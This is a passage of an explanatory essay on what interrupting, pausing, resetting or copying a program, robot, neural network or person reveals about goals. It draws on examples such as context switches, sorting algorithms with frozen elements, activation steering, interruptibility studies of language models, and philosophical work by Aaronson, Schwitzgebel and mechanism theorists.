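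A process is a program that is currently running. A laptop may have several hundred processes but only a few processor cores to run them on, so the operating system gives each process a very short turn and then moves on to another. Programmers call this a context switch. Suppose that one process is adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and has just added 600:

1. A timer sends a signal to the processor, which breaks off and hands control to the operating system.
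2. The operating system copies the contents of the processor's registers into memory. Registers are small stores for whatever the processor is working on, such as the running total of 180,300 and the address of the next instruction.
3. The operating system loads the saved register contents of another process, which then has its turn.
4. Later, it copies the first process's values back into the registers, and that process adds 601.

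The process reaches the correct total, 500,500, as if it had never stopped. Unless it checks a clock, it has no information that it was interrupted.

If someone kills the process instead, the operating system discards its registers and its memory. The program is still on the disk, but running it again starts the count from 1. To avoid starting over, a program can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of its state, to the disk every so often and continue from the latest one after a crash. If it crashes after adding 600 and its last checkpoint was at 500, it restarts with a total of 125,250 and adds the numbers from 501 to 600 again.

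Repeating those steps does no harm here, because the checkpoint restores the total as well as the count. But restoring a checkpoint does not undo what the process has already done in the outside world. If it had been sending bills to 1,000 customers, a hundred of them would get a second bill, just as the tea robot put a second teabag in the cup.

A context switch doesn't support the resumption argument, even though the process resumes its task at exactly the right point and we know what stored the task while the process was stopped. A process that prints random letters forever resumes just as perfectly, so resuming shows that something saved the state, but not that the state included a goal. The mechanism argument also fails. Someone can pause the adding program, set it back to 500 or make it start over by typing a different command, so when it starts over, we learn more about the command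 than about the program.

### Two tidying robots

Six books lie in a pile on the floor, next to a shelf with six empty slots. One robot follows a script: put the top book from the pile in slot 1, then the new top book in slot 2, and so on up to slot 6. A second robot, in an identical room, has a stored picture of the finished room, with a book in every slot and nothing on the floor. It compares the room with the picture, moves one book from the floor to an empty slot, and compares again. It stops when the room matches the picture.

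Somebody switches both robots off after each has shelved three books, erases their working memory and switches them on again. The script robot starts from its first instruction. It takes the fourth book and pushes it against slot 1, which is already full, so the book falls on the floor. The fifth and sixth books fall the same way. For each of its last three instructions, the robot closes its gripper on the empty space where the pile used to be.

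The comparing robot finds three books on the floor and three empty slots on the shelf, and it finishes the job by moving the books into the slots. It has no memory of starting the job, but it doesn't need one because the shelf shows how far it has got.

A better script would also have worked after the interruption. Suppose the instructions were "put the red book in slot 1, put the blue book in slot 2", and so on, and the robot skipped any book that wasn't in the pile. After the restart, it would skip the three books already on the shelf and shelve the other three. To tell this robot from the comparing robot, someone could take the blue book off the shelf during the interruption and leave it on the floor away from the pile. The robot with the better script would skip the book because it looks only in the pile, but the comparing robot would put it back.

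The effect of erasing a robot's memory depends on where its goal is stored. The goal may be in the code, as when a programmer writes "repeat until no books are on the floor". It then survives anything that leaves the program intact. The comparing robot's goal is in stored data, the picture. If someone deletes the picture, the robot stands idle in a half-tidied room, and if someone replaces it with a picture of six books in a pile, the same code will take the books off the shelf. A goal can also be in the surroundings. If the robot reads its goal from a note on the door each time it starts, it will keep that goal even after everything inside it is erased, unless someone changes the note.

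A robot can store its goal and the record of its progress in different places. The comparing robot keeps its goal on a disk and its progress on the shelf, so either can survive without the other. The original script robot doesn't store the goal of a tidy room anywhere. Its script refers to books and slots, and only the programmer had the finished room in mind.

### Sorting numbers with broken parts

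Switching off a whole robot is a crude interruption compared with the one in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, where Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) disabled parts of a running procedure and let the rest continue. They were interested in how developing animals reach the right shape after damage, as when tadpoles with scrambled faces still turn into frogs with their features in the right places. As a simple model, they used short, familiar procedures for putting a list of numbers in order.

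In an ordinary bubble sort, one program goes along the list and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues gave every number its own copy of the rule. Each number compares itself with its neighbours and swaps with the left one if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with the right one if it is larger. They adapted insertion sort and selection sort in the same way. In their insertion sort, numbers move left one place at a time into a part of the list that is already in order. In their selection sort, each number tries to swap directly into a target position, which may be far away.

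They then froze up to three numbers. A movable frozen number never starts a swap, but others can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is. Zhang and colleagues counted an error wherever a number was smaller than the one before it, and averaged the final errors over 100 runs:

| Procedure | Frozen numbers | One frozen | Two frozen | Three frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | Movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
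| Bubble sort | Immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection sort | Movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Selection sort | Immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

These versions made fewer errors than the ordinary ones, in which a central program controls the whole list. But a low error count doesn't always mean that the list is nearly in order. In the bubble sort, numbers only swap with their neighbours, so nothing can get past a frozen number. The numbers on each side sort themselves separately, and errors can remain only between the frozen number and its two neighbours, so one frozen number causes at most two errors. If it sits in the middle of a long shuffled list, though, about half of the other numbers will be stuck on the wrong side.

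Zhang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that their lists can take detours, like William James's Romeo and unlike his iron filings. They found that the lists sometimes became less sorted before becoming more sorted, which they call delayed gratification. They scored it as the later gain minus the loss, divided by the loss. For the bubble sort, the average score rose steadily from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. For the insertion sort it rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and the selection sort showed no clear trend. They conclude that the bubble and insertion sorts backtrack more when there are more obstacles, although neither program contains instructions for dealing with obstacles.

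The score of 0.24 with nothing frozen suggests another explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured how sorted a list was by the percentage of numbers that are larger than the one before, counting the first number as correct. By this measure, the list 3, 4, 1, 2 is 75% sorted. The bubble sort may then swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 3, 1, 4, 2, a list that is only 50% sorted. But the swap made progress, because it reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from four (3 and 1, 3 and 2, 4 and 1, 4 and 2) to three.

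The same is true of every swap in both the bubble sort and the insertion sort. Two neighbours trade places only if they are in the wrong order, so each swap corrects one pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. If we measure progress by the number of wrongly ordered pairs, these lists never backtrack, however many numbers are frozen. The rising scores show that frozen numbers changed the order of the swaps, but not that the lists took a detour. The selection sort is a better candidate for a detour, because in one of the study's examples a number that cannot get into the third position takes the fourth instead. However, its scores were the ones that showed no clear trend.

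Zhang and colleagues deliberately use "goal" in a minimal sense, to mean any end state that a system can reach to some extent despite obstacles. A sorted list is a goal in that sense, but so is the bottom of the bowl for the marble. They also say no magic is involved, since everything the lists do follows from the rules.

Critics have mostly objected to other parts of the work. When Zhang and colleagues mixed numbers that followed different procedures, numbers with the same procedure tended to cluster partway through the sort, though none of the procedures included a rule for clustering. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, the forum user vladiim replies that giving each number its own rule creates a different system from the original algorithm. Complex patterns in systems of that kind have been familiar at least since John Conway's Game of Life in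 1970. This is a reasonable point about novelty, but a familiar pattern could still involve a goal.

In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation 1 between Gunnar Babcock, Daniel McShea, Mark Solms, and Michael Levin*, the neuroscientist Solms accepts that the sorting procedure found a novel solution to a novel problem, but not that it used feeling to do so. He may be conceding too much, at least about the bubble sort, which leaves the obstacle in place and sorts each side separately. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, objects to artificial agents in general, arguing that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm's target comes from outside. His objection concerns whether the goal is the algorithm's own, not whether the algorithm can reach it with broken parts.

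If someone stopped the bubble sort halfway through and ran it again on the half-sorted list, it would finish sorting, because each step only compares neighboring numbers. The list preserves the program's progress, as the shelf does for the comparing robot.

### Editing what a network is about to do

Engineers can read the sorting rules and the robots' scripts, but they can't read a trained neural network that way because nobody wrote its rules. Training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs score well. After that, the weights usually stay fixed, and each input produces a temporary pattern of activations as it passes through the network. Researchers can alter the activations without changing the weights, much as a laser can silence a mouse's neurons without cutting the connections between them.

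An early example is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which studied a network that received a picture of a maze containing a piece of cheese and chose to move up, down, left or right, or stay put. In training, the network was rewarded for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares, so a network that headed for that corner would usually have done well too. The researchers weakened the network's pull towards the cheese by editing its activations while it was running.

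The edit didn't erase the pull permanently, because the network computes each move from only the current picture and the same weights. An edit therefore affects only the moves during which someone applies it. Pausing the network between two moves, whether for a second or a year, also makes no difference, because it has no plan in progress to lose.

A network that carries activations from one move to the next could have such a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for one in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of what its moves would do, and nobody had programmed it to plan.

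Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's activations. For each square of the grid, a probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Other probes did the same for the network's own route. Each probe used only the 32 activation values for that square in one layer of the network, yet it did far better than a probe that looked at the corresponding part of the board. Put together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could also watch these paths change. In one case, the network began to extend a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

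Like the recordings from the mice's premotor cortex, these readings leave open whether the pattern guides the behaviour or merely accompanies it. To find out, Bush and colleagues changed the activations to represent a different plan, and showed that this could steer the network into carrying out that plan.

This changed the network's route but not its tendency to push boxes onto targets, which depends on the weights. Similarly, the mice that lost their decision to lick left were still thirsty. If someone wiped the network's activations in the middle of a puzzle, it would still have its weights and receive the board as input, so it could presumably form another plan. The new plan would start from the boxes' current positions and might differ from the old one.

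### Weights and context in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from its weights and its context. The weights are normally the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. The context is the text so far, including the user's request and everything the model has already written.

Suppose someone asks a model to plan a week of dinners and stops it after Wednesday. If the computer keeps the text, the model can continue with Thursday an hour later, on the same computer or on another with the same weights. The computer also stores intermediate results to save time, but it can recompute them from the text. If someone deletes the text, the dinner plan is gone, but the model will still tend to do what the next user asks, because that tendency comes from the weights, which haven't changed.

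For longer jobs, programmers often have the model write notes to a file. A new run that starts with an empty context can read the notes and continue, as the tidying robot does with the note on the door.

Stopping the model between two tokens is therefore harmless if the text survives, but an interruption that adds to the text may not be. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this with mathematics and programming problems, on models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They first let a model finish its reasoning uninterrupted and measured the length. Then they cut the reasoning off at a chosen point between 10% and 90% of that length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue.

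The interruption took one of three forms. A hard interrupt ended the model's reasoning and made it answer at once. A soft interrupt was a request to hurry. An update changed the problem, for example by correcting the range of scores that a jury could award from "0 to y" to "1 to y".

After hard interrupts, the models generally did better the later the interruption came, so their unfinished reasoning was of some use. But on harder problems, models interrupted early often went on reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times its usual length. In programming tasks they sometimes reasoned in the comments of the code. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes gave its answer first and then wrote out reasoning that could no longer affect it. This model seems to have been following a routine past the point where it was useful, like the rats that ran into the walls of the shortened maze, rather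 than showing determination to solve the problem.

Soft interrupts did little harm on easy problems. On harder ones, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave wrong answers, which lowered accuracy by up to 30%.

Updates caused the largest losses. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. In about 80% of the errors that followed an update at the 30% mark, the model had doubted the correction or failed to incorporate it. In the jury example, one model noticed that the correction contradicted the original problem and went back and forth about which to believe. Wu and colleagues had told the models in advance to expect updates, so they had no good reason to be suspicious.

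As a remedy, Wu and colleagues followed the update with a few sentences in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user and would now revise its reasoning. This removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on the harder ones. The weights were the same with and without these sentences, so the added text was enough to determine which version of the question the model tried to answer. Revising usually took less computation than starting again, which suggests that the models were reusing some of their earlier work.

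When a model ignores an update, a simpler explanation than a firm goal is that the context already contained pages of reasoning about the old problem and only a sentence or two about the new one. If persistence were the sign of a goal, the models that failed to update would have firmer goals than the ones that succeeded.

Most of the models tested were fairly small ones that anyone can download, because companies that sell access to larger models don't let outsiders interrupt the models' reasoning. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better, so the kinds of error are more informative than the percentages.

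### New instructions in the middle of a task

The models in that study only wrote text, so everything they had done was in the context. A model that operates a web browser also leaves traces on the websites it uses. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map. About 60% of the way through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition, and everything the model had already done stayed in place.

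When the update added a requirement, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks and the weakest, Mistral-Large-3, about 23%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the update. Zou and colleagues compared these runs with runs in which the model never received the update, not with runs in which it had the full instructions from the start, so we can't tell how many of Opus's failures the interruption caused. Some of the tasks may have been too hard anyway.

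The comparison shows that the updates changed what the models did. When the update added a requirement, Opus completed 70 tasks that it had failed without the update, and failed only one that it had completed without it. When the update corrected a mistake, most models completed almost nothing if they never received it, as one would expect if they kept pursuing the mistaken goal.

The models didn't usually start over, either. After an added requirement, the average number of actions per task changed by less than one for every model. Every model wrote more text, from about 38 extra tokens per task to about 1,700. On tasks that a model completed both with and without the update, the update generally added little work, which suggests that the model had kept most of what it had already done.

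Further updates usually helped, but they also gave the models more of the information they needed, so the improvement isn't evidence that interruptions themselves help. One model, DeepSeek-V3.1, did slightly worse with three updates than with two.

One of the failures came from outdated information left on a website. A model was using the site's map to compare walking and driving times to a university. It had already filled in a starting point and requested directions when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In the unsuccessful run, the new starting point was in the model's context but the old one was still in the "From" box, and the model reported the times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the box and requested the directions again before it answered.

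## Are people and programs alike in how they can be interrupted?

People and programs can both resume their old goals after a pause, as a patient can after anaesthesia and a program can after being saved to disk and reloaded. But engineers can also restore a program to an exact earlier state or run a second copy of it, and surgeons can't do either to a patient.

Some of these differences may last only until techniques improve. A difference of principle would remain however good the techniques became.

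| What happens | To a program | To a person | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone stops it and lets it resume | At any step, for any length of time | Under anaesthetic, or briefly with no measurable brain activity | Present technique |
| Someone returns it to an earlier state | Exactly, from a saved copy | Only roughly, through loss of memory | Technique, unless physics rules out copying a brain |
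| Someone copies it | Exactly, as often as they like | Not at all | The same |
| Someone replaces its goal | By changing its instructions or retraining it | Mostly by giving her a reason | Present technique |
| Everyone leaves it alone | It runs on only if somebody built it to | She keeps thinking and acting while awake | Design |

### Being stopped partway

When a timer interrupts the adding program, the operating system saves everything the program needs to resume. When the phone rings, Maya has to notice it, decide whether it matters more than the tea, and remember for herself where she left off.

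Cooper and Franks (1993), in *Interruptibility as a Constraint on Hybrid Systems*, argued that any computer model of the mind must be able to handle interruptions. A creature that cannot fully predict its world will meet events, such as the arrival of a predator, that interrupt whatever it is doing. The requirement applies to a model of any mental task, because handling interruptions is not a separate skill, as reading is.

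Cooper and Franks were writing about hybrid models, which combine explicit rules with networks of neuron-like units. Designers were joining the two in a fairly ad hoc way, and Cooper and Franks wanted a principle to guide them. They began by defining an interruption in each kind of system. In a rule-based system, each part has a state s and an input i, and a rule T gives its next state:

s(t+1) = T(i(t), s(t)).

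If the part ends up in some other state, something has interrupted it. An interruption can also block or garble a message between two parts. In a network, it changes the strength of a connection or makes a unit malfunction.

They then asked how closely interruptions at one level of a model must match interruptions at the other. The strictest requirement is that each kind of interruption at one level corresponds to exactly one kind at the other. The loosest allows an interruption at one level to have no counterpart at the other, and this fits both brains and computers. For example, a context switch interrupts the processor but not the calculation, and silencing one side of a mouse's premotor cortex interrupted its neurons but usually not its choice.

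Cooper and Franks also noticed that an ordinary network cannot interrupt itself. Signals passing between its units are its normal operation, so any interruption has to come from outside. People do interrupt themselves, as Maya does when she remembers that there is no milk. Cooper and Franks suggested adding connections that stop a unit from firing regardless of its other inputs. A model also needs a way to decide what happens to the old goal. In a design by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, a scheduler interrupts the current activity when a more urgent motive arrives, and the old goal may then be suspended or abandoned.

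Both people and programs can ignore some interruptions but not others. Maya can let the phone ring, but she can't ignore an anaesthetic. The adding program can't ignore the timer, but Soar, a computer model of thinking, can ignore an interruption because it weighs the interruption against other options before letting it take effect. The contrast between Maya's phone and the adding program's timer is still one reason to treat interrupts in ordinary computing as a separate matter, which Cooper and Franks leave to "fend for itself".

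### Running on without a prompt

In *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, the commenter who said that processors go quiet when nothing excites them added that a computer left alone keeps repeating essentially the same pattern. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) had tried to turn a similar intuition into a definition. They proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, and that it senses and acts on that environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. The agenda counts as its own even if a designer put it there.

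A thermostat meets these conditions, and Franklin and Graesser accept that it therefore counts as an agent. Their example of a mere program is a payroll program. Its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and it fails the "over time" condition because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. For the same reasons, a spell checker that runs only on request is typically not an agent, but one that corrects mistakes as the user types might be.

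The word "coma" suggests a comparison with people. A sleeping person barely passes the test, because she turns over when uncomfortable and wakes up if the baby cries. Under anaesthetic she senses nothing and does nothing, like the payroll program between paydays. Franklin and Graesser might reply that she has temporarily stopped being an agent, since they say that a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a room without light. But if agency is a capacity, as Ferrero holds, she keeps it under anaesthetic, and the robot presumably keeps it in the dark.

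A patient in circulatory arrest depends on other people to restart her circulation, just as a payroll program needs somebody to start it. The ability to wake up by herself therefore doesn't distinguish the patient from the program.

Franklin and Graesser's examples suggest a better reading of "over time". They count a program named Sumpy as an agent. Sumpy tidies and backs up files, and one of its parts puts it to sleep whenever the computer is busy. No process on a shared processor runs continuously, but Sumpy seems to qualify because its work before and after a sleep belongs to one continuing job. A payroll program could meet the "over time" requirement too if it starts itself on the last day of each month and keeps running totals for the tax year, because what it writes in March affects what it reads in April.

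A language model between requests is in the same position as the payroll program. Its weights sit in storage, and nothing is happening on a particular user's task. While it is answering, each word it writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so for a few seconds it comes close to meeting the definition. If a programmer adds a timer that runs it every hour to read its notes and check a mailbox, it meets the definition all day. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the test classifies the whole arrangement rather than the model, and a few lines of code can change the result.

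Whether an agent keeps running without a prompt depends on its design. Most people can't help doing so, because an awake brain stays active even in a dark, silent room. But a programmer can make a program do the same, and it need not repeat the same pattern if each run adds to the notes that the next one reads.

### Being given another goal

Swapping the tidying robot's picture for one of books on the floor gives it a new goal, and the robot has no basis for objecting. Maya would probably hang up on a stranger who called and told her to wash the dishes. The caller who tells her that her father is in hospital does replace her goal, but only because she already cares about her father.

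Chai and Railton point out that natural agents revise their ultimate goals as well as the steps towards them. Their explanation is that the more an agent's responses are built in, the less it can adapt when circumstances change. Some programs are also harder to redirect than the tidying robot. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and changing what a model tends to refuse may require retraining it.

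Nobody can edit a person's long-term goals directly, because nobody knows in enough detail how the brain stores them. If someone did, the obstacle to changing them would be ethical.

### Copying and rewinding

If people and programs differ in principle in how they can be interrupted, the difference most likely involves copying. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson began exploring one such difference because of the problems that copyable people would cause. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he imagines a mountaineer who makes backups of herself before a dangerous climb and comes home safely. The backups are now an expensive nuisance, and he asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither.

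Copying would also make it hard for people to know what to expect. Aaronson adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin while Maya is unconscious in a white room. If it lands tails, the experimenter wakes her. If it lands heads, the experimenter makes a thousand copies of her and wakes each in an identical white room. The puzzle is how likely Maya should think heads is when she wakes up. Half seems reasonable, since the coin was fair.

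Now suppose that after heads, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue and only one is white. Maya wakes up in a white room. If she starts from one half, Bayes' rule gives

P(heads | white) = (½ × 1/1000) / (½ × 1/1000 + ½ × 1) = 1/1001.

She should then be almost certain of tails, which many people find as hard to accept as odds of 1,000 to 1 on heads in the original puzzle. But she can give heads an even chance in the second puzzle only if she accepts those 1,000 to 1 odds in the original.

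These problems would not arise if nobody could copy a mind perfectly, and quantum mechanics may make perfect copying impossible. According to the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state generally destroys it. Aaronson's idea is that microscopic events might change whether a neuron fires, and that the effects might grow until they change what a person does, though he doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer.

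Whether this matters depends on whether the brain has what Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". This is a description that an observer could obtain without destroying the brain, and that would predict its behaviour very well apart from ordinary random noise. A list of neurons and their connection strengths might be enough. Computers have such a layer, which is why people can copy programs. Aaronson considers it an open question whether brains do, and says the puzzles about copies are not evidence either way.

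In the same talk, from 2014, Aaronson went further and explored the idea that consciousness requires a system to keep turning microscopic events into permanent records. Anything that someone could completely rewind would then not be conscious. By 2024, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he was applying the contrast to chatbots. He observed that he had never wanted to frame an AI's poem, because he could get a thousand equally good ones by refreshing the page. In his view, a program that anyone can rewind and run again never "commits" to anything, whereas a person who publishes a book has made one choice out of a limited life. He admitted that this is unfair to the AI, which might seem just as committed if nobody saw its other attempts. According to *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, he was still defending the contrast in 2025, against the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher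 Joe Carlsmith among others.

### Is the difference one of principle?

According to a reply in the forum discussion *Scott Aaronson on free will*, a copyable mind, such as a simulated Aaronson, would be puzzled by all the same cases but could not solve them by saying that nobody can copy it. If it can solve them some other way, people can use that solution too and have less reason to hope that brains are uncopyable.

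The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a different objection in the comments on *My podcast with Dan Faggella*. In her thought experiment, a scientist kidnaps a baby, Alice, and replaces any unknown quantum states in her brain with ones he has prepared and recorded. She grows up, becomes a computer scientist and marries Bob. The scientist's records would in principle let him copy her. Should Bob stop thinking of her as a person when he finds out? If an explosion destroys the records, does she suddenly become conscious? It is hard to believe that anything about Alice depends on those records. Aaronson had already told Kosoy that he would revise his speculations if the evidence went against them.

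Preserving a goal doesn't require a perfect copy. Maya's brain is never in the same quantum state twice, yet she can still want to repaint her kitchen from one month to the next. Aaronson would answer that a single chain of causes connects Maya today with Maya last month, while a copy would have no such link to the finest details of her brain. That may be a good reason to deny that the copy is Maya, but the copy could still walk into the kitchen and start painting. So even if physics rules out exact copies, a good enough technique might return someone to roughly the state she was in last Tuesday, with the intentions she had then.

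The no-cloning theorem would not separate people from machines either. Aaronson mentions that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, suggested building powerful AI only on noisy analogue hardware, which would be harder to copy, until researchers know how to make it safe. If Aaronson is right about brains, a machine of that kind might be on the same side of his line as Maya.

Another problem with rewinding is that restoring a program doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending bills. A chatbot's discarded poems are a favourable example for Aaronson because they leave little behind. An agent that has deleted someone's photographs or bought a plane ticket is about as committed as a person who has done the same.

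Aaronson's remarks on erasing the past support this. He told his audience in 2014 that burning the books and silencing the witnesses would come nowhere near removing every record of an atrocity. Light and disturbed air would still carry traces, and removing those would mean running history backwards. One of his readers, Daniel Freeman, made a related point about simulated people. The more a simulation exchanges signals with the outside world, for instance through a microphone, the more it shares that world's direction of time. A program with an email account is therefore not fully reversible, though a sealed simulation might be.

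### What a pause or a reset can do to someone

A being has moral standing if it matters, for its own sake, how others treat it. Moral standing is different from agency. A thermostat is an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, but switching it off doesn't wrong it. How people treat a newborn baby matters a great deal, even though she can't plan anything.

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel stipulates that Shriya, the AI in his example, is a conscious person with humanlike emotions. She backs herself up once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and the following week a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. It feels to her as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August.

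Shriya would have felt the same on waking if somebody had simply switched her off in March. A pause and a reset can feel identical from the inside, but in this case the original Shriya lived through those five months, and in July she promised to give lectures in China. Schwitzgebel thinks that the restored Shriya should perhaps keep this promise, but that maybe she need not if the backup was five years old. Death comes in degrees on this view, and the accident would be much more like an ordinary death if the backup dated from when she was five.

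Crimes are a harder case. Suppose Shriya also committed a crime in July. The restored Shriya might say that if someone had put the March backup into a second body straight away, she wouldn't be to blame for what the other Shriya did in July, and that her actual situation differs only in the delay. A reader of the essay replied that criminals who didn't mind being restored could then escape punishment by resetting themselves. That is a good reason for a court to punish her, but it doesn't show that she is guilty.

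Schwitzgebel also considers someone who secretly deletes Shriya's backup. Even if she never needs it or finds out that it is gone, that person has wronged her by putting her at risk. This helps answer Aaronson's question about AI systems with copies on many servers: how could a printout in a distant closet determine whether deleting one is murder? If death comes in degrees, the printout matters because it limits what the deletion destroys. Deleting a conversation with a language model leaves the weights untouched, so whether anyone has died would depend on whether the individual was the weights or something that existed only in that conversation.

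Aaronson suggested in 2014 that one could undo the torture of a rewindable program by running it backwards. He conjectured that such a program isn't conscious, in which case there was no suffering to undo. Without that conjecture, the suggestion is much less comforting, since a painful operation still hurts a patient even if a drug later makes them forget it.

Pausing someone can be wrong even if it erases nothing. Suppose a doctor keeps Maya unconscious for five months without her consent. She wakes with every memory and plan intact, but her father died while she was unconscious, and she could not be with him. If somebody leaves the tea robot unplugged for the same five months, its goal may survive just as well. But unless the robot can have experiences, only the person who wanted the tea has missed anything.

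## What can interrupting a mechanism show about a goal?

Unplugging the tea robot shows that it needs electricity, but not whether it has a goal. Similarly, an anaesthetist learns nothing about Maya's plans for the afternoon by putting her to sleep. Yet according to the mechanism argument, such interruptions show that a pursuit is nothing more than a mechanism running. Whether they can show this depends on what an experimenter can learn about a whole by interfering with its parts. Philosophers of science have studied that question closely since about 2000, mainly in relation to neuroscience.

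### Which parts belong to a mechanism?

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. The organisation matters too, because the molecules would not reach the second cell if the two were too far apart. Scientists explain the signal by describing, without gaps, how each stage produces the next.

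On this account, a mechanism may or may not have a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a later, looser definition that is meant to cover mechanisms that serve no end, such as the one by which a river wears away its bank. But every mechanism is a mechanism for some particular behaviour. Maya has one for lifting kettles and another for digesting lunch, but there is no single mechanism for Maya as a whole. Researchers therefore have to choose a behaviour before they can say which parts belong to its mechanism. If they choose lifting the kettle, they may identify every nerve and muscle involved without learning whether she wants to make tea or fill a hot-water bottle.

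Not everything inside a system contributes to a given behaviour. Waste products in the eye, for instance, do nothing for colour vision. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a way to identify the parts that do contribute, called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism of a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part.

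Couch (2011), in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, illustrates this with the pupil. Eye drops that stop the pupil from working properly impair the eye's control over how much light reaches the retina. In the other direction, an experimenter can block some of the light entering the eye and see whether the pupil responds. If both effects occur, the pupil belongs to the mechanism for controlling brightness. Interrupting one part is therefore only half of Craver's test. Couch objects that the test provides evidence that a part is relevant but doesn't explain what relevance is. That is less of a problem here, because anyone who interrupts an agent to learn about its goal is looking for evidence.

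### Four cold flats

Four identical flats have thermostats set to 20°C. Each thermostat has a sensor, a stored set temperature and a switch. It turns the heater on when the sensor reads below 19.5°C and off when it reads above 20.5°C. At midnight one winter night, somebody interferes with the heating in each flat, and by morning all four are at 12°C.

| What somebody did | What the thermostat does now | The goal of 20°C |
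|---|---|---|
| Blocked the heater | Keeps calling for heat | Obstructed |
| Cut the sensor's wire | Ignores the temperature of the room | Lost |
| Changed the set temperature to 12°C | Keeps the room at about 12°C | Replaced |
| Cut the power | Nothing | Paused |

Further experiments would distinguish these cases, although a thermometer reading alone would not. If a neighbour warms the first flat to 21°C with a portable heater, the thermostat stops signalling for heat, so it must still be comparing the room's temperature with 20°C. If the afternoon turns colder, the third flat stays at about 12°C while the others cool further.

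The second thermostat's goal is "lost" in the sense that nothing the thermostat does is directed at 20°C any more, even though the number 20 is still in its memory. Without a reading, this thermostat switches the heater off. One with a different design might treat the broken wire as a sign of extreme cold and heat the room to 35°C, which isn't directed at 20°C either. Someone who identifies the goal with the stored number would say that the goal has survived but has no effect until somebody mends the wire.

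A power cut pauses a thermostat's goal only if the thermostat keeps its set temperature. If it restarts at a factory setting of 16°C, the power cut has replaced the goal.

Blocking the heater, cutting the wire or cutting the power would have stopped the heating whether the thermostat was set to 18°C or 23°C, so the stop doesn't show what the thermostat's goal was. Changing the set temperature is much more informative. If someone tries 14°C, 16°C and 18°C in turn, the room settles near each of them, and an observer can work out what the setting does. In general, we learn more about a system's goal when altering a part redirects the system than when removing the part stops it. Editing the Sokoban network's activations to represent a different plan was informative for this reason, whereas wiping them would have shown only that the network needed them.

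An alteration can change a system's direction without changing its goal. A bent axle pulls a car to the left, but the driver corrects for it and still gets home. If an alteration has replaced the goal, the system should reach the new outcome and return to it after a disturbance, as the third thermostat does when the afternoon turns colder.

The temperature a room returns to after a disturbance can't show whether the thermostat has a new goal or is pursuing its old one with bad information. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20°C, but a lamp next to the sensor keeps it 3°C warmer than the rest of the room. The room settles at about 17°C, and returns to 17°C after somebody opens and closes a window. Without the lamp, lowering the setting to 17°C would have the same effect on the room. The thermostat compares the sensor's reading with the setting, and to tell the two cases apart, an observer has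 to know which of those numbers is supposed to track the room's temperature.

Living things can be misled in the same way. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that a goal-directed action starts and stops in response to a marker for the relevant condition, not the condition itself. The platelets that form blood clots, for instance, have no receptor for injury. They respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein they reliably meet when a blood vessel is damaged. A clot that forms when it shouldn't may block an artery. Hill and colleagues can call this a mistake because clotting has a function for the organism. The thermostat's function depends on the people in the flat, who would say that the lamp had misled it. If Maya misread a thermometer and let her flat get cold, she could say for herself that she had made a mistake and had not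 changed her mind.

### How a stop can mislead

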